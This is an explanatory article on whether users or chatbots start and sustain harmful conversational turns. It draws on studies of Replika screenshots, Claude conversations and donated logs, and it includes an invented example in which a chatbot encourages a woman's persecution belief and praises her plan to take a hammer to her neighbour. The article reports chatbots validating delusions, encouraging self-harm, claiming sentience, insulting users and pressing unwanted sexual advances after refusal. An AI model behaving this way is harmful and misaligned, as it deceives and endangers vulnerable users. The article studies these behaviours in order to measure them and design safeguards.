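# Who starts and who sustains a harmful turn in a conversation with a chatbot

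## What does it mean to start a harmful turn, and to sustain one?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best known, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which produce text one piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. People use them for office work and homework, and also for company and comfort. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health.

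A harmful turn is the point at which a conversation begins to move toward a false belief, self-harm, violence or abuse. For example, a user may come to believe that the chatbot has become conscious and that he alone knows it. A chatbot may encourage a user's suicidal thoughts, or a user's fantasy of revenge may become a plan with a date and a method. The message that sets off the turn is the trigger, and whoever sends it starts the turn. One or both parties then sustain the turn if they keep the harmful line going by affirming it, elaborating on it or failing to leave it. Different parties can start and sustain the same turn, and a safety measure that works against one may do nothing about the other.

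### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot's model writes each reply from the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, explains that the input for each turn contains all the previous history plus the new message, and that the reply then becomes part of the input for the next turn. A model's context is the earlier messages and stored memories it reads before it writes. Because the context includes the model's own replies, a mistaken sentence in one reply becomes part of the input for every later reply, and nothing in the mechanism marks it as mistaken.

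Current Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (words or fragments of words) of context, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* compares to three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the application asks the model to summarise it, and the summary replaces the original. Summaries can drop details, so if the model had already accepted a user's delusion, its summary might keep the delusion and lose the doubts the user voiced early on. This is an inference from how the summarising works, not a measured effect.

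Memory features extend the context beyond a single conversation. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. Since 2025 a background process has also condensed many conversations into a picture of the user, so that a new chat starts "from shared context rather than from scratch", according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Users can also carry context between conversations by hand. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, one participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, and pasted it into one conversation after another.

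*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the context changes what a model writes. It took real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and had newer models write the next reply. When a history included 350 more of the earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user voiced suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of such a rise could come from a model continuing what the chatbot had already been doing, so the study controlled for how often the same behaviour appeared in the chatbot's earlier messages. Length still had an effect. With every 100 extra messages, the rate of delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points and the rate of discouraging harm fell by about 4 points.

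Stored profiles of users can also make chatbots more sycophantic. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models on two weeks of context from 38 users and found the largest increases in over-agreement when the context was a memory profile of the user, such as 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, found that replies to users of quite different backgrounds contained more affirmations and deferential phrases when memory was on. The *DelusionEval* experiment, by contrast, found no clear effect of extra messages on sycophancy. That result may be compatible with Jain and Park's, since the shorter histories in *DelusionEval* already had as many as twenty messages.

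### Endorsement, sycophancy and persistence

An endorsement is a message that treats a delusional or harmful idea as true or good. As a working definition, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) counts a message as endorsing a delusion if it shows apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible and is not a joke, a figure of speech, a hypothesis or part of a story. Human raters applied this definition unevenly. Their agreement was .60 for chatbot messages and .53 for user messages, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Sympathy is different from endorsement. When coding the logs, Moore and colleagues separate replies that acknowledge the pain behind a suicidal thought from replies that help the person act on it.

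Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user. It shows over many messages, whereas an endorsement is a single message. A chatbot can also be sycophantic without endorsing anything dangerous, for example by overpraising a poem. Researchers differ on what counts as sycophancy. Jain and Park distinguish overly affirmative replies from replies that adopt the user's viewpoint. The coding of the logs is broader and includes replies that merely restate what the user said, which make up 36.3% of all chatbot messages in the logs. A high figure for sycophancy therefore does not necessarily mean that the chatbot agreed with anything false.

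An escalation moment is a short stretch in which the danger in a conversation rises sharply. Persistence is the continuation of harmful content over many messages or many conversations. The logs cover 19 users, 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages. The median conversation had 14 messages but the average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations must contain much of the material. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together. In the typical pattern that Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes, the user presents a grandiose or paranoid idea, and the model affirms it and sometimes helps to construct the world around it.

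### Three tests of who started it

At least three tests could settle who started a harmful turn: who first raised the subject, who first treated it as true or good, or who first moved it toward action. The codes for the chat logs make much the same distinctions, with separate labels for chatbot messages that bring up themes such as awakening machines, endorse a delusion, or give practical help with violence or self-harm.

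The tests give different results in this invented conversation of eight messages. In message 1, a woman who has been sleeping badly writes that her new upstairs neighbour seems to walk from room to room whenever she does, and asks, half joking, whether he could be following her through the floor. In message 2, the chatbot explains how footsteps carry through a building and recommends earplugs. In message 3, she says it has now happened three nights running, but adds that it is probably nothing. In message 4, the chatbot tells her that three nights make a pattern, that her instincts are sound and that the man is monitoring her. In message 5, she replies that she has suspected this for weeks, and mentions a missing parcel and a strange car. In message 6, the chatbot arranges all this in a timeline and labels it evidence. In message 7, she says she will go upstairs tonight with a hammer and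 make him admit it. In message 8, the chatbot praises her courage and helps her word the accusation.

The woman raised the subject in her opening question. The chatbot was the first to treat it as true, in message 4, just after she had played it down. The harmful turn started there, because until then the conversation could have ended with earplugs. The woman then moved the conversation toward action, with the hammer. Both sustained the turn, she with the parcel and the car, and the chatbot with the timeline and the praise.

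Small changes to the conversation would change the verdict. If the chatbot had suggested in message 6 that she keep a log of the man's movements, one might say that the chatbot first moved the conversation toward action, though it is debatable whether keeping a log counts. She also says she has suspected this for weeks, and we can tell from a transcript only who first wrote that the idea was true, not who first believed it. Some real conversations have no clear first endorsement. Mehta and colleagues mention exchanges that seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually became sincere.

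Raising a subject is the weakest of these grounds for saying someone started the harm. A person in distress often should raise it, and talking about suicidal thoughts can help. The user also doesn't always pick the topic. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion chatbot whose conversational goals they didn't know at first. Control passed back and forth turn by turn. Some participants felt pushed when the chatbot kept probing a topic, and saw an abrupt change of subject as the chatbot taking over. The first endorsement is a better test for a false belief, and the first step toward action matters at least as much for violence or self-harm.

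### The punctuation problem

People can disagree even when the test is clear, because each message in a conversation also responds to the one before. The transcript fits the woman's claim that she went upstairs because the chatbot told her the man was monitoring her. It also fits a defender's claim that the chatbot wrote this because she had reported three suspicious nights.

Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson described this difficulty in their 1967 book *Pragmatics of Human Communication*. In a passage reproduced in Krimpedia's *Discrepant punctuation*, they give the example of a husband who withdraws and a wife who nags. He says he withdraws because she nags, and she says she nags because he withdraws. If his moves are numbered odd and hers even, she groups them as 1-2-3, 3-4-5 and so on, while he groups them as 2-3-4, 4-5-6. Each puts their own move in the middle of the group,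 as a mere reaction to the other's. The book calls this division of a continuous exchange into causes and effects "punctuation", and quotes an earlier joke about a laboratory rat that has trained its experimenter to give it food whenever it presses the lever. Krippendorff's *Punctuation* illustrates the idea with the string "abababa", which is a repetition of "ab" or of "ba" depending on the observer.

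More facts may not end such a quarrel. *Rediscovering Interpersonal Punctuation* (2023), an article for psychotherapists, points out that spouses can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about where the trouble began, because either of them can always start the story earlier. People also tend to choose the starting point that flatters them. *The Interactional View*, by the textbook authors Griffin, Ledbetter and Sparks, concludes that asking such a couple who started it only feeds their struggle for control.

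The comparison with a marriage has limits, because a chat has a first message and a complete record, and a marriage has neither. A model's replies are also easier to trace to their causes than a user's. Apart from the model's training and some randomness in word choice, its reply depends on a context that somebody could in principle read in full, while a user's messages also depend on a life that no transcript contains. Memory features make the model's replies harder to trace, because a reply may draw on a note from months ago, and OpenAI warns that the sources ChatGPT lists under an answer may not show everything that shaped it.

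### What researchers can still measure

Unlike a therapist, the designer of a safety measure cannot entirely set aside the question of who started a harmful turn, because the measure has to act on one party's messages at a particular time. Three kinds of measurement help, and none requires identifying a true beginning.

One approach is to look at order in time. Mehta and colleagues use the economist Clive Granger's idea that there is some evidence of influence if one party's past messages improve the prediction of the other's next message, beyond what the other's own past predicts. They apply it to influence in both directions and to each party's influence on itself. This evidence isn't proof, because something outside the conversation could affect both parties. For example, a week without sleep could make a user's messages stranger, which could make the chatbot's messages stranger too, and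 some of the user's decline might then be wrongly attributed to the chatbot.

Researchers can also measure what changes after a given kind of message. In the chat logs, Moore and colleagues compare how often a behavior occurs within the three messages after such a message with how often it occurs overall. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too. But romantic messages come in clusters, so this ratio partly reflects the kind of conversation already under way.

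The strongest method is to alter one side's messages and hold the rest fixed. *DelusionEval* does this for the chatbot. At each user message, the model under test receives the exact original history and writes a reply. The researchers score the reply and then discard it, so the next item starts from the real transcript. *AI Psychosis* (2026) illustrates the same approach on a small scale with two replies to one persecutory message. The ordinary reply elaborates the suspicion and implicitly validates it, while the reply under a safety intervention avoids endorsing it and offers other support.

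When Moore and colleagues replayed the conversations with GPT-4o, the model behind most of the originals, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the originals. But they had picked those conversations because they contained harmful replies, so almost any rerun would look better. A replay also cannot show what the user would have written after a different answer. Finding that out would require varying a chatbot's replies to vulnerable people and observing the effects, which Mehta and colleagues rule out as unethical. Evidence of how users' messages affect chatbots is therefore likely to remain stronger than evidence of the reverse.

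### Which conversations, and which safeguards

Distinguishing who starts a harmful turn from who sustains it matters most when the user did not set out to do harm. Deliberate misuse is the extreme case. Someone who gets a chatbot's help with an attack he has already planned raises the subject, approves of it and moves it toward action himself. The woman with the noisy neighbour had no such plan. The order of messages is not enough to settle whether she or the chatbot's maker deserves blame, morally or in law.

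People who build chatbots have to choose when to step in. An escalation-time intervention is a safety measure that a dangerous message triggers, such as a crisis response with a helpline number. A persistence intervention limits or interrupts a long exchange, for example by capping session length or clearing the context. In the invented conversation, a filter for violent intent would react to the hammer in message 7, three messages after the chatbot had told the woman that her neighbour was monitoring her. Clearing the context after message 6 would remove the timeline from what the model reads, but the woman would still remember it. If the chatbot had meanwhile saved a memory about a neighbour who watches her, the next conversation could begin with that.

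## Who usually starts it, the user or the chatbot?

It depends on the type of harm. When a companion chatbot insults its user or makes an unwanted sexual advance, the chatbot has usually started the harmful turn. When a conversation strengthens a false belief, the user has more often introduced the belief, or at least the suspicion, and the chatbot has confirmed it. Neither answer is based on a count. Three large studies of real conversations are relevant, but none recorded who sent the triggering message in each case, and the way each study collected its conversations biases the answer.

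### Four roles for a companion chatbot

Replika is an app for creating a virtual friend or romantic partner. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied screenshots of Replika conversations that users had posted on the app's largest Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023. The sample contained 35,390 excerpts, typically only a few exchanges long, from 10,149 users. Two researchers coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts by hand, and the language model GPT-4o coded the rest. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 10,371 excerpts (29.3%). That share may be too high, because the researchers found such behaviour in only 454 (22.7%) of the 2,000 excerpts they coded themselves.

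One study distinguishes four roles a chatbot can play in a harm, based on who initiated the harmful behaviour and whether the chatbot was directly or indirectly involved. A chatbot is directly involved if it carries out the behaviour or assists with it, and indirectly involved if it encourages the behaviour or fails to object.

| | Chatbot directly involved | Chatbot indirectly involved |
|---|---|---|
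| **Chatbot initiates** | *Perpetrator*: a user asks what Replika has learned about them, and it answers that they are a failure. | *Instigator*: Replika mentions a liking for knives and describes the feeling of cutting. |
| **User initiates** | *Facilitator*: a user wants to drink to excess, and Replika says it would be glad to help. | *Enabler*: a user talks of jumping off a tall building, and Replika agrees enthusiastically. |

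The chatbot starts the harmful turn when it acts as a perpetrator or instigator, and sustains a turn that the user started when it acts as a facilitator or enabler. Zhang and colleagues give examples of all four roles but do not count them, so their results don't show whether Replika or its users started more of the harm.

Their counts by type of behaviour roughly indicate who started the harm. They found 658 cases of verbal abuse and 1,358 of disregard, as when a user said their daughter had been bullied and Replika remarked that it was Monday. These are mostly things the chatbot does to the user. Self-harm (304 cases) and substance abuse (468) are less one-sided, since users often raise these subjects themselves. These counts suggest that Replika started most of the harm, but the researchers looked only for harmful behaviour by the chatbot, so they didn't count exchanges in which a user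 wrote something dangerous and Replika replied sensibly.

Some users also set out to provoke the chatbot. In a popular challenge on the forum, people handed Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do, and some reported that it then harmed animals or committed murder in the simulation.

Role-play makes initiation hard to judge in other ways. One user wrote that they fell to the ground, and Replika responded by shooting them in the head. The researchers class Replika as the perpetrator, which seems right, because the user's fall didn't invite violence. In another scene, Replika walked in with two beers and a bottle of cocaine, and the user wrote that they had overdosed and died. Replika counts as the instigator because it brought the drugs, although the user made the scene fatal. If the instigator were instead whoever first moved the conversation toward serious harm, it might be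 the user.

The screenshots probably exaggerate how often the chatbot starts. People post what surprises or upsets them, which favors an unprompted insult over a chatbot agreeing with the user's own gloomy remark. Users also choose where a screenshot begins, so someone who had been taunting Replika for ten minutes could post only its reply. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who post may have unusual experiences and that screenshots leave out context.

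### Unwanted sexual advances

The strongest evidence of chatbots starting harmful turns concerns sex. Zhang and colleagues found 1,678 cases of sexual misconduct by Replika, 16.3% of all the harmful behaviour they identified. Only misinformation was more common. The category includes unwanted advances, sexual conversations involving minors, and messages that make light of unethical sexual practices, so the number of unwanted advances must be lower. The researchers do not report that number separately.

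Luka originally reserved erotic role-play in Replika for adults with a paid subscription. But a growing number of other users complained that Replika flirted aggressively or made advances, sometimes even after they refused. They included people who thought of it as just a friend and some who were underage. In one exchange, Replika wrote that it grabbed the user by the hair and kissed them, and when the user told it to stop, it asked whether it should. After an outcry, Luka shut down erotic role-play in early 2023, then restored it for selected users a month later.

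These cases are easier to classify than most because the user says no, and so has plainly not joined in. When a user develops a false belief, they usually do join in at some point, which makes it hard to tell whose idea it was. A screenshot of the refusal may leave out an earlier romantic scene that the user enjoyed, but enjoying one scene does not mean agreeing to the next. In these exchanges, the chatbot both starts the harmful turn and sustains it.

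It is less clear why Replika behaved this way. Some users suspected that it had learned from other people's erotic or abusive chats, but the study did not test this. If they were right, users helped start the harm, but they were not the same users who suffered it. The app's design may also matter, because companion chatbots often open conversations and ask probing questions, which gives them more chances to raise a subject than a chatbot that waits for a request.

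This evidence covers one app and ends in March 2023, so it cannot show how often today's companion chatbots make such advances.

### False beliefs in ordinary conversations

A random sample of conversations can show how common a harm is among ordinary users, which screenshots from a forum cannot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used Claude models to read the conversations. A smaller model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest.

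One of the ratings was for "reality distortion potential", the risk of a conversation leading the user to false beliefs. The researchers rated the risk because they often couldn't tell from a transcript what the user ended up believing. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, a severe rating meant that the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or presented made-up information as fact. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) were rated severe. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones daily. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, and the researchers consider this figure a probable minimum.

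The severe rate is less exact than it looks. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, this counts a "severe" from the model and a "moderate" from the human as a match.

Sharma and colleagues sorted 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion into 132 clusters of similar cases to see how the distortion came about. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of what the user already believed. The second most common was false precision, meaning specific answers to questions that nobody can answer. Outright fabrication was rare. The most common pattern among users was to seek out the distortion and build on it, and users seldom checked their beliefs against reality. In most clusters, the distortion escalated during the conversation, spreading to more beliefs or producing a stranger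 picture of the world.

If starting a harmful turn means raising the subject, users started most of these. It is less clear who first treated the false belief as true. In one cluster, users already suspected that someone was watching or persecuting them, and asked questions such as "am I crazy?" The chatbot replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy. Like the woman with the noisy neighbour, some of these users may have half doubted the idea until the chatbot endorsed it. In another cluster, users announced that they were prophets, shamans or God and asked the chatbot to agree, so they had presumably endorsed the belief first.

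The clusters cannot show who usually starts a harmful turn, because each one combines about 55 conversations on average. The researchers coded each cluster's description and weighted it by the cluster's size, so if a description mentioned that users escalated, every conversation in that cluster counted as one in which the user escalated. This method does not preserve the order of messages within each conversation.

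Users also asked Claude to judge their relationships, including whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them. Claude sometimes called the partner "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the user to leave. The user raised the topic and asked for a judgment, but the damaging content of that judgment came from Claude. These conversations were more often stable than escalating, perhaps because users kept coming back for rulings on one situation rather than building up a theory.

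The sample may understate how often users start the harm, because the screening step removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, and the user most clearly starts the harm in those. But some of the harm that users appear to start may have begun with the chatbot, because the researchers could analyse only one conversation at a time. If a chatbot had introduced a belief on Monday and the user brought it back on Tuesday, the Tuesday conversation would look as though the user had started it.

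The two studies' results may differ because companion chatbots start harm while general assistants only go along with it, but the age of the models and the way the conversations were chosen could also explain the difference. The Replika excerpts end in early 2023, while about 60% of the Claude conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model. Users also chose which Replika conversations to post, and a random sample might contain far more in which the chatbot simply agreed with the user.

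### Long conversations from people who were harmed

Moore and colleagues collected whole conversations, many of them very long, from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of the users came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences, and others came through contacts in the media.

The researchers drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, in five groups: sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, the user's mental health, and harm to oneself or others. For example, one code marks messages in which the chatbot claims to have feelings, and another marks those in which the user says they feel alone. A language model applied the codes to every message, reading the three preceding messages for context.

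Seven people then checked a sample of 560 messages, with three rating each message. On the same scale from chance to perfect as before, their agreement with one another was .61, and the model's agreement with their majority was .57. In the half of the sample chosen at random, the model found 49 matches while the human majority found 25, so frequencies taken from the logs are probably too high for at least some codes. For the two most sensitive codes, researchers read every match and kept 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts.

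Even allowing for some overcounting, the conversations were extreme. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and all 19 treated it as a person. Every user received messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient.

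Mehta and colleagues report that the chatbots also endorsed delusions more often than the users did, in 28.6% of their messages against 15.3%. These percentages don't show who started it, because a chatbot could take up a user's belief and then repeat it far more often than the user did. Their statistical model of the same logs suggests that users set off sharp rises in delusion and chatbots keep them going.

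The same caution applies to romance. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. These figures don't show that users lead and chatbots follow, because the researchers began each measurement at a message from the user, so the user always came first within the window.

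Suppose that a user and a chatbot take turns sending 1,000 messages in total, and that both write romantically only during one stretch of 100 messages. Overall, 10% of the chatbot's messages are romantic. If the user began the romance, all 50 of the user's romantic messages get a romantic reply, so such a reply is 10 times as likely as usual. If the chatbot began it, the user writes the last romantic message, so 49 of the 50 get a romantic reply, which is 9.8 times as likely as usual. The ratio is almost the same whoever began the romance.

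Measuring in the other direction, from the chatbot's messages to the user's, would give nearly the same numbers. It would be better to find the first romantic message in each conversation and check who wrote it. Even that could give the wrong answer if the user had pasted in a ritual message from an earlier conversation, because the chatbot might have written the romantic words in it.

Donated logs are biased toward severe cases. One participant died by suicide. Someone who spent an evening on a strange theory and then lost interest has no reason to join a support group or donate a transcript, so we can't tell from the logs how many conversations begin the same way but never become harmful. One user accounts for 31% of all the messages, and two users for almost half, so a few people dominate the totals. Five participants donated only one conversation each, and if they had used a chatbot before,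 the logs may not include where the problem began.

### Spirals that began as fiction or work

In many of these cases the first message was harmless. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had lost touch with reality while using chatbots. They had often started with practical or creative tasks, and only later turned to the chatbot for emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. One described using it at first "as a resource tool" and eventually to vent emotions. Several came to believe that the chatbot was alive, and some developed romantic attachments they had not been looking for. The participants were looking back after deciding that something had gone wrong, so they may have forgotten early signs or made the beginning sound more ordinary than it was.

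The chat logs partly support them, since several spirals there also grew out of ordinary requests. One user wanted career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another user, who was writing a screenplay, grew attached to one of its characters and had the chatbot play the part. This user developed romantic feelings after the chatbot wrote love letters.

In other cases, the chatbot itself seems to have introduced the false idea. One user discussing physics came to believe, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation, that they had invented a way to see into the future. Another user raised the question of whether AI is sentient, and brought up articles and other people's accounts that contradicted the idea. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others were trying to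 suppress.

In other conversations, the user clearly went first. One user asked the chatbot to list the supernatural powers currently in their body, and the chatbot went along with it. Some cases fall in between. When a user asked for mind-blowing insights about philosophy and reality, the chatbot responded with a new framework for physics called "Stillness Wave Theory", which they then developed together. The user had asked for something astonishing but not for anything false, and the chatbot could have offered real physics.

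In gradual cases, it may be impossible to identify one message as the trigger. Asking for a love letter is normal when writing a screenplay, and a rater who saw only that request would find nothing wrong with it. The trouble began when the user started to read the letters as addressed to them, and the transcript may not contain a message that marks the change.

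## Who keeps it going, message by message?

The chatbot mostly keeps the harmful turn going, according to the most detailed analysis so far, and mainly through the effect of its earlier messages on its later ones. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (revised October 2026), Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the logs of the 19 harmed users. For each message, the model estimates how much more likely the earlier messages from the user and from the chatbot made it, so nobody has to identify a trigger.

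They conclude that users have a strong but brief effect on chatbots, and that chatbots have a longer-lasting effect on users and an even longer one on themselves. Their figures give fairly good support to the claim that chatbots sustain delusions, but much weaker support to the claim that users have the stronger immediate effect. The logs alone can't show whether the chatbots changed what users believed or only echoed it.

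### The four influence pathways

An influence pathway is a route by which earlier messages affect later ones. Two speakers make four pathways, and Mehta and colleagues give each a name:

- User to chatbot is "belief mirroring": the chatbot takes up what the user believes.
- Chatbot to user is "belief reinforcement": the chatbot strengthens or escalates the user's belief.
- User to self is "belief entrenchment": people tend to stick to a belief once they have put it into words.
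- Chatbot to self is "self-consistency maintenance": a language model learns to write likely continuations, and a reply that contradicts its earlier replies is usually an unlikely one.

All four may be at work in the invented conversation about the noisy neighbour. When the chatbot drew up its timeline of evidence, the woman had just mentioned the parcel and the car, and the chatbot had already told her that the man was monitoring her. Both the timeline and her own statement that she had suspected him for weeks may have influenced her decision to go upstairs with a hammer.

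A large set of conversations can show, up to a point, how much each pathway contributed, though a single conversation can't. Sometimes only the user or only the chatbot endorses a delusion, and what each of them writes next helps to separate the pathways.

### How the model works

A language model labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. The statistical model predicts each label from the earlier labels in the same conversation.

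It does this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds: an extra 0.5 multiplies them by 1.65, an extra 1 by 2.72 and an extra 2 by 7.39. With U for the user and C for the chatbot, the two equations are:

log-odds that a user message endorses = α(U) + β(CU) × z(CU) + β(UU) × z(UU)

log-odds that a chatbot message endorses = α(C) + β(UC) × z(UC) + β(CC) × z(CC)

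Each α is a baseline, the log-odds when no earlier endorsement is having any effect. Each z is a running total of past endorsements along one pathway, which fades with time, and each β is the strength of that pathway. Before each new message by the speaker under influence, the running total changes as follows:

z(t) = e^(−λ) × (z(t−1) + u(t))

Here u(t) counts new endorsements. For influence between the speakers, these are the other party's endorsements since this speaker last wrote. For self-influence, u(t) is 1 if the speaker's own previous message endorsed a delusion and 0 if it didn't. The decay rate λ sets how fast the total fades, and the half-life is ln 2 / λ, measured in messages by the influenced speaker. Every total resets to zero at the start of each conversation. The baselines and strengths can vary by user, but each pathway has one decay rate for all users.

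### Does the chatbot's side add anything?

Mehta and colleagues first tested whether their model needed the chatbot-to-user pathway. They fitted a second model without it, in which chatbots can copy users but users' messages depend only on their own earlier messages. This applies Granger causality, a test of influence through prediction, to delusions.

The full model fitted the data better than the model without the pathway. Its log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the data, was −128,601.92, compared with −130,105.75. Twice the difference gives a χ² of 3,007.66 with three degrees of freedom, where about 16 would be enough for p < 0.001.

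A value this large doesn't mean the effect is large, because tiny improvements add up over the 180,921 user messages in the logs. Averaged over those messages, the gain is equivalent to giving each label that actually occurred about 0.8% more probability. The test provides good evidence that users' messages depend on what the chatbot wrote before, but little evidence of how strongly they depend on it.

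### How strong each pathway is

The sizes come from the estimates for each pathway. The table's strengths, half-lives and average influence are Mehta and colleagues' figures. The other two columns, which they do not report, come from putting their average estimates into their equations.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life (messages) | Effect on the next message | Limit after an unbroken run | Average influence in the logs |
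|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.24 | 2.54 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.39 |

A user's endorsement affects the chatbot's next reply only slightly more than a chatbot's endorsement affects the user's next message (0.59 versus 0.53). β is twice as large for the user's influence on the chatbot, but decay applies before an endorsement has its first effect, and more than three quarters of the user's influence is gone by the next reply. By the message after that, the chatbot's endorsement has the larger effect, at 0.22 versus 0.13 for the user's.

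The estimate of 2.57 is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −3.16 to 8.31, so the data are compatible with no effect for the average user. The paper's text says that none of the four intervals includes zero, but its table of estimates shows that this one does. The chatbot-to-user interval is far narrower, from 0.98 to 1.55.

There is better evidence that some users had a strong effect. User-to-chatbot influence rose above 2 log-odds in 3.5% of messages, compared with 0.8% for chatbot-to-user influence. At the average strength, user-to-chatbot influence could not exceed 0.76, even with an endless run of endorsements, one before each reply. Most of these spikes must therefore come from users whose effect was far above average, or from several user messages in a row before a reply. The estimated effect varied very widely between users (a standard deviation of 3.77), though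 Mehta and colleagues warn that this estimate rests on only 19 people. A few users probably did set off sharp rises in delusion, but the typical user may not have.

The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest pathway, adding 1.08 to the log-odds on average, nearly three times as much as any other. It was above 2 in 25.8% of messages, compared with 2.8% for the user's influence on themselves. Sycophancy, which people who write about delusional conversations usually blame, covers only the two pathways between the speakers. If the estimate is right, a chatbot that has begun to endorse a delusion can continue endorsing it for a while with little further encouragement.

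Chatbots and users seem to be influenced by their own past endorsements of delusions in similar ways. The half-lives are almost the same, and one endorsement adds about 4.0 log-odds in total over the chatbot's later messages, against 3.0 over the user's. The chatbot's average self-influence is higher mostly because chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as users did, so more influence had usually built up from their earlier messages. Chatbots may have endorsed delusions more often partly because a long reply has more room for an endorsing sentence than a short question does.

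Mehta and colleagues also measured how long influence stayed raised once it had risen. The chatbot's influence on itself remained correlated with its earlier level for 17 messages, the user's influence on themselves for nine, the chatbot's influence on the user for eight and the user's influence on the chatbot for five. This ranking adds less than it appears to, because a fading total of past events is always correlated with its own recent values, even if the events are random. The slower the total fades, the longer the correlation lasts, and the four pathways rank in exactly the order of their half-lives.

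### A worked example

The following figures, like the two calculated columns, aren't in the paper. They describe an imaginary user and chatbot, using the average estimates throughout. In a new conversation, the chatbot's baseline is −2.56, so 7.2% of its messages would endorse a delusion. The user's baseline is −2.87, or 5.4%.

Suppose the user writes that the neighbours are sending her signals through the radiator. The chance that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion rises from 7.2% to 12.2%. If the chatbot answers sensibly and she doesn't bring it up again, the chance for the following reply falls to 8.1%, so her remark has little effect by then.

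When the chatbot endorses the idea, the chance that the user's next message also endorses it rises from 5.4% to 8.8%. The chance that the chatbot's own next reply does so rises more, from 7.2% to 16.6%.

As the chatbot keeps endorsing, its self-influence rises from 0.95 after one endorsement to 2.96 after five, when the next reply has a 60% chance of endorsing too. The self-influence levels off at about 4.0, because each new endorsement then only replaces the influence that has faded. At that level, the chance is 81%, even if nothing the user writes adds to it.

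Recovery is slow. After a long run of harmful replies, the chatbot's self-influence falls below 0.5 only once it has written about eight clean replies in a row. The first has only a 19% chance of being clean, and the chance that all eight are clean is a little over 1%. Any relapse along the way partly restores its self-influence. A user who has repeatedly endorsed the delusion needs about seven clean messages of her own to bring her self-influence down as far. Her influence on the chatbot is far weaker, and falls from 0.76 to 0.17 after one clean message from her.

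### What could pass for self-influence

The model's main weakness is that it has no term for a conversation's topic. A user may discuss awakened machines in one conversation and recipes in another. If a topic tends to produce endorsements, they will cluster in conversations about it, and the model will attribute the cluster to influence because it includes only who endorsed what, and when.

A made-up case shows how large this effect could be. Half of a user's conversations are about a secret theory of physics, and the chatbot endorses a delusion in 60% of its messages there. The other half are about cooking and work, and it does so in 2% of its messages. Within each conversation, the chatbot's messages are independent, so none affects the next. Yet when all the conversations are pooled, the chatbot endorses a delusion 58% of the time after a message that did so, and only 19% of the time after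 one that didn't. The difference, about 1.8 in log-odds, comes entirely from the subject of the conversation.

The model gives each user a separate baseline, which accounts for some users being more deluded than others throughout, but it has no separate baseline for each conversation. A topic that stayed fixed for a whole conversation would tend to produce a longer half-life than the two or three replies that Mehta and colleagues found, while topics that come and go within a conversation would fit that half-life well. Topic probably accounts for some of the chatbot's apparent influence on itself, and some of the user's, but nobody has measured how much. Editing the chatbot's past messages and observing its next reply would test its influence on itself more directly, without harming anyone.

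Each label may also depend partly on the messages before it, because the labelling model saw the previous three. It might mark a bare "yes, exactly" as an endorsement after a claim about awakened machines but not after a recipe. This could make all four pathways look stronger between nearby messages, though it couldn't by itself produce an effect that lasts many messages.

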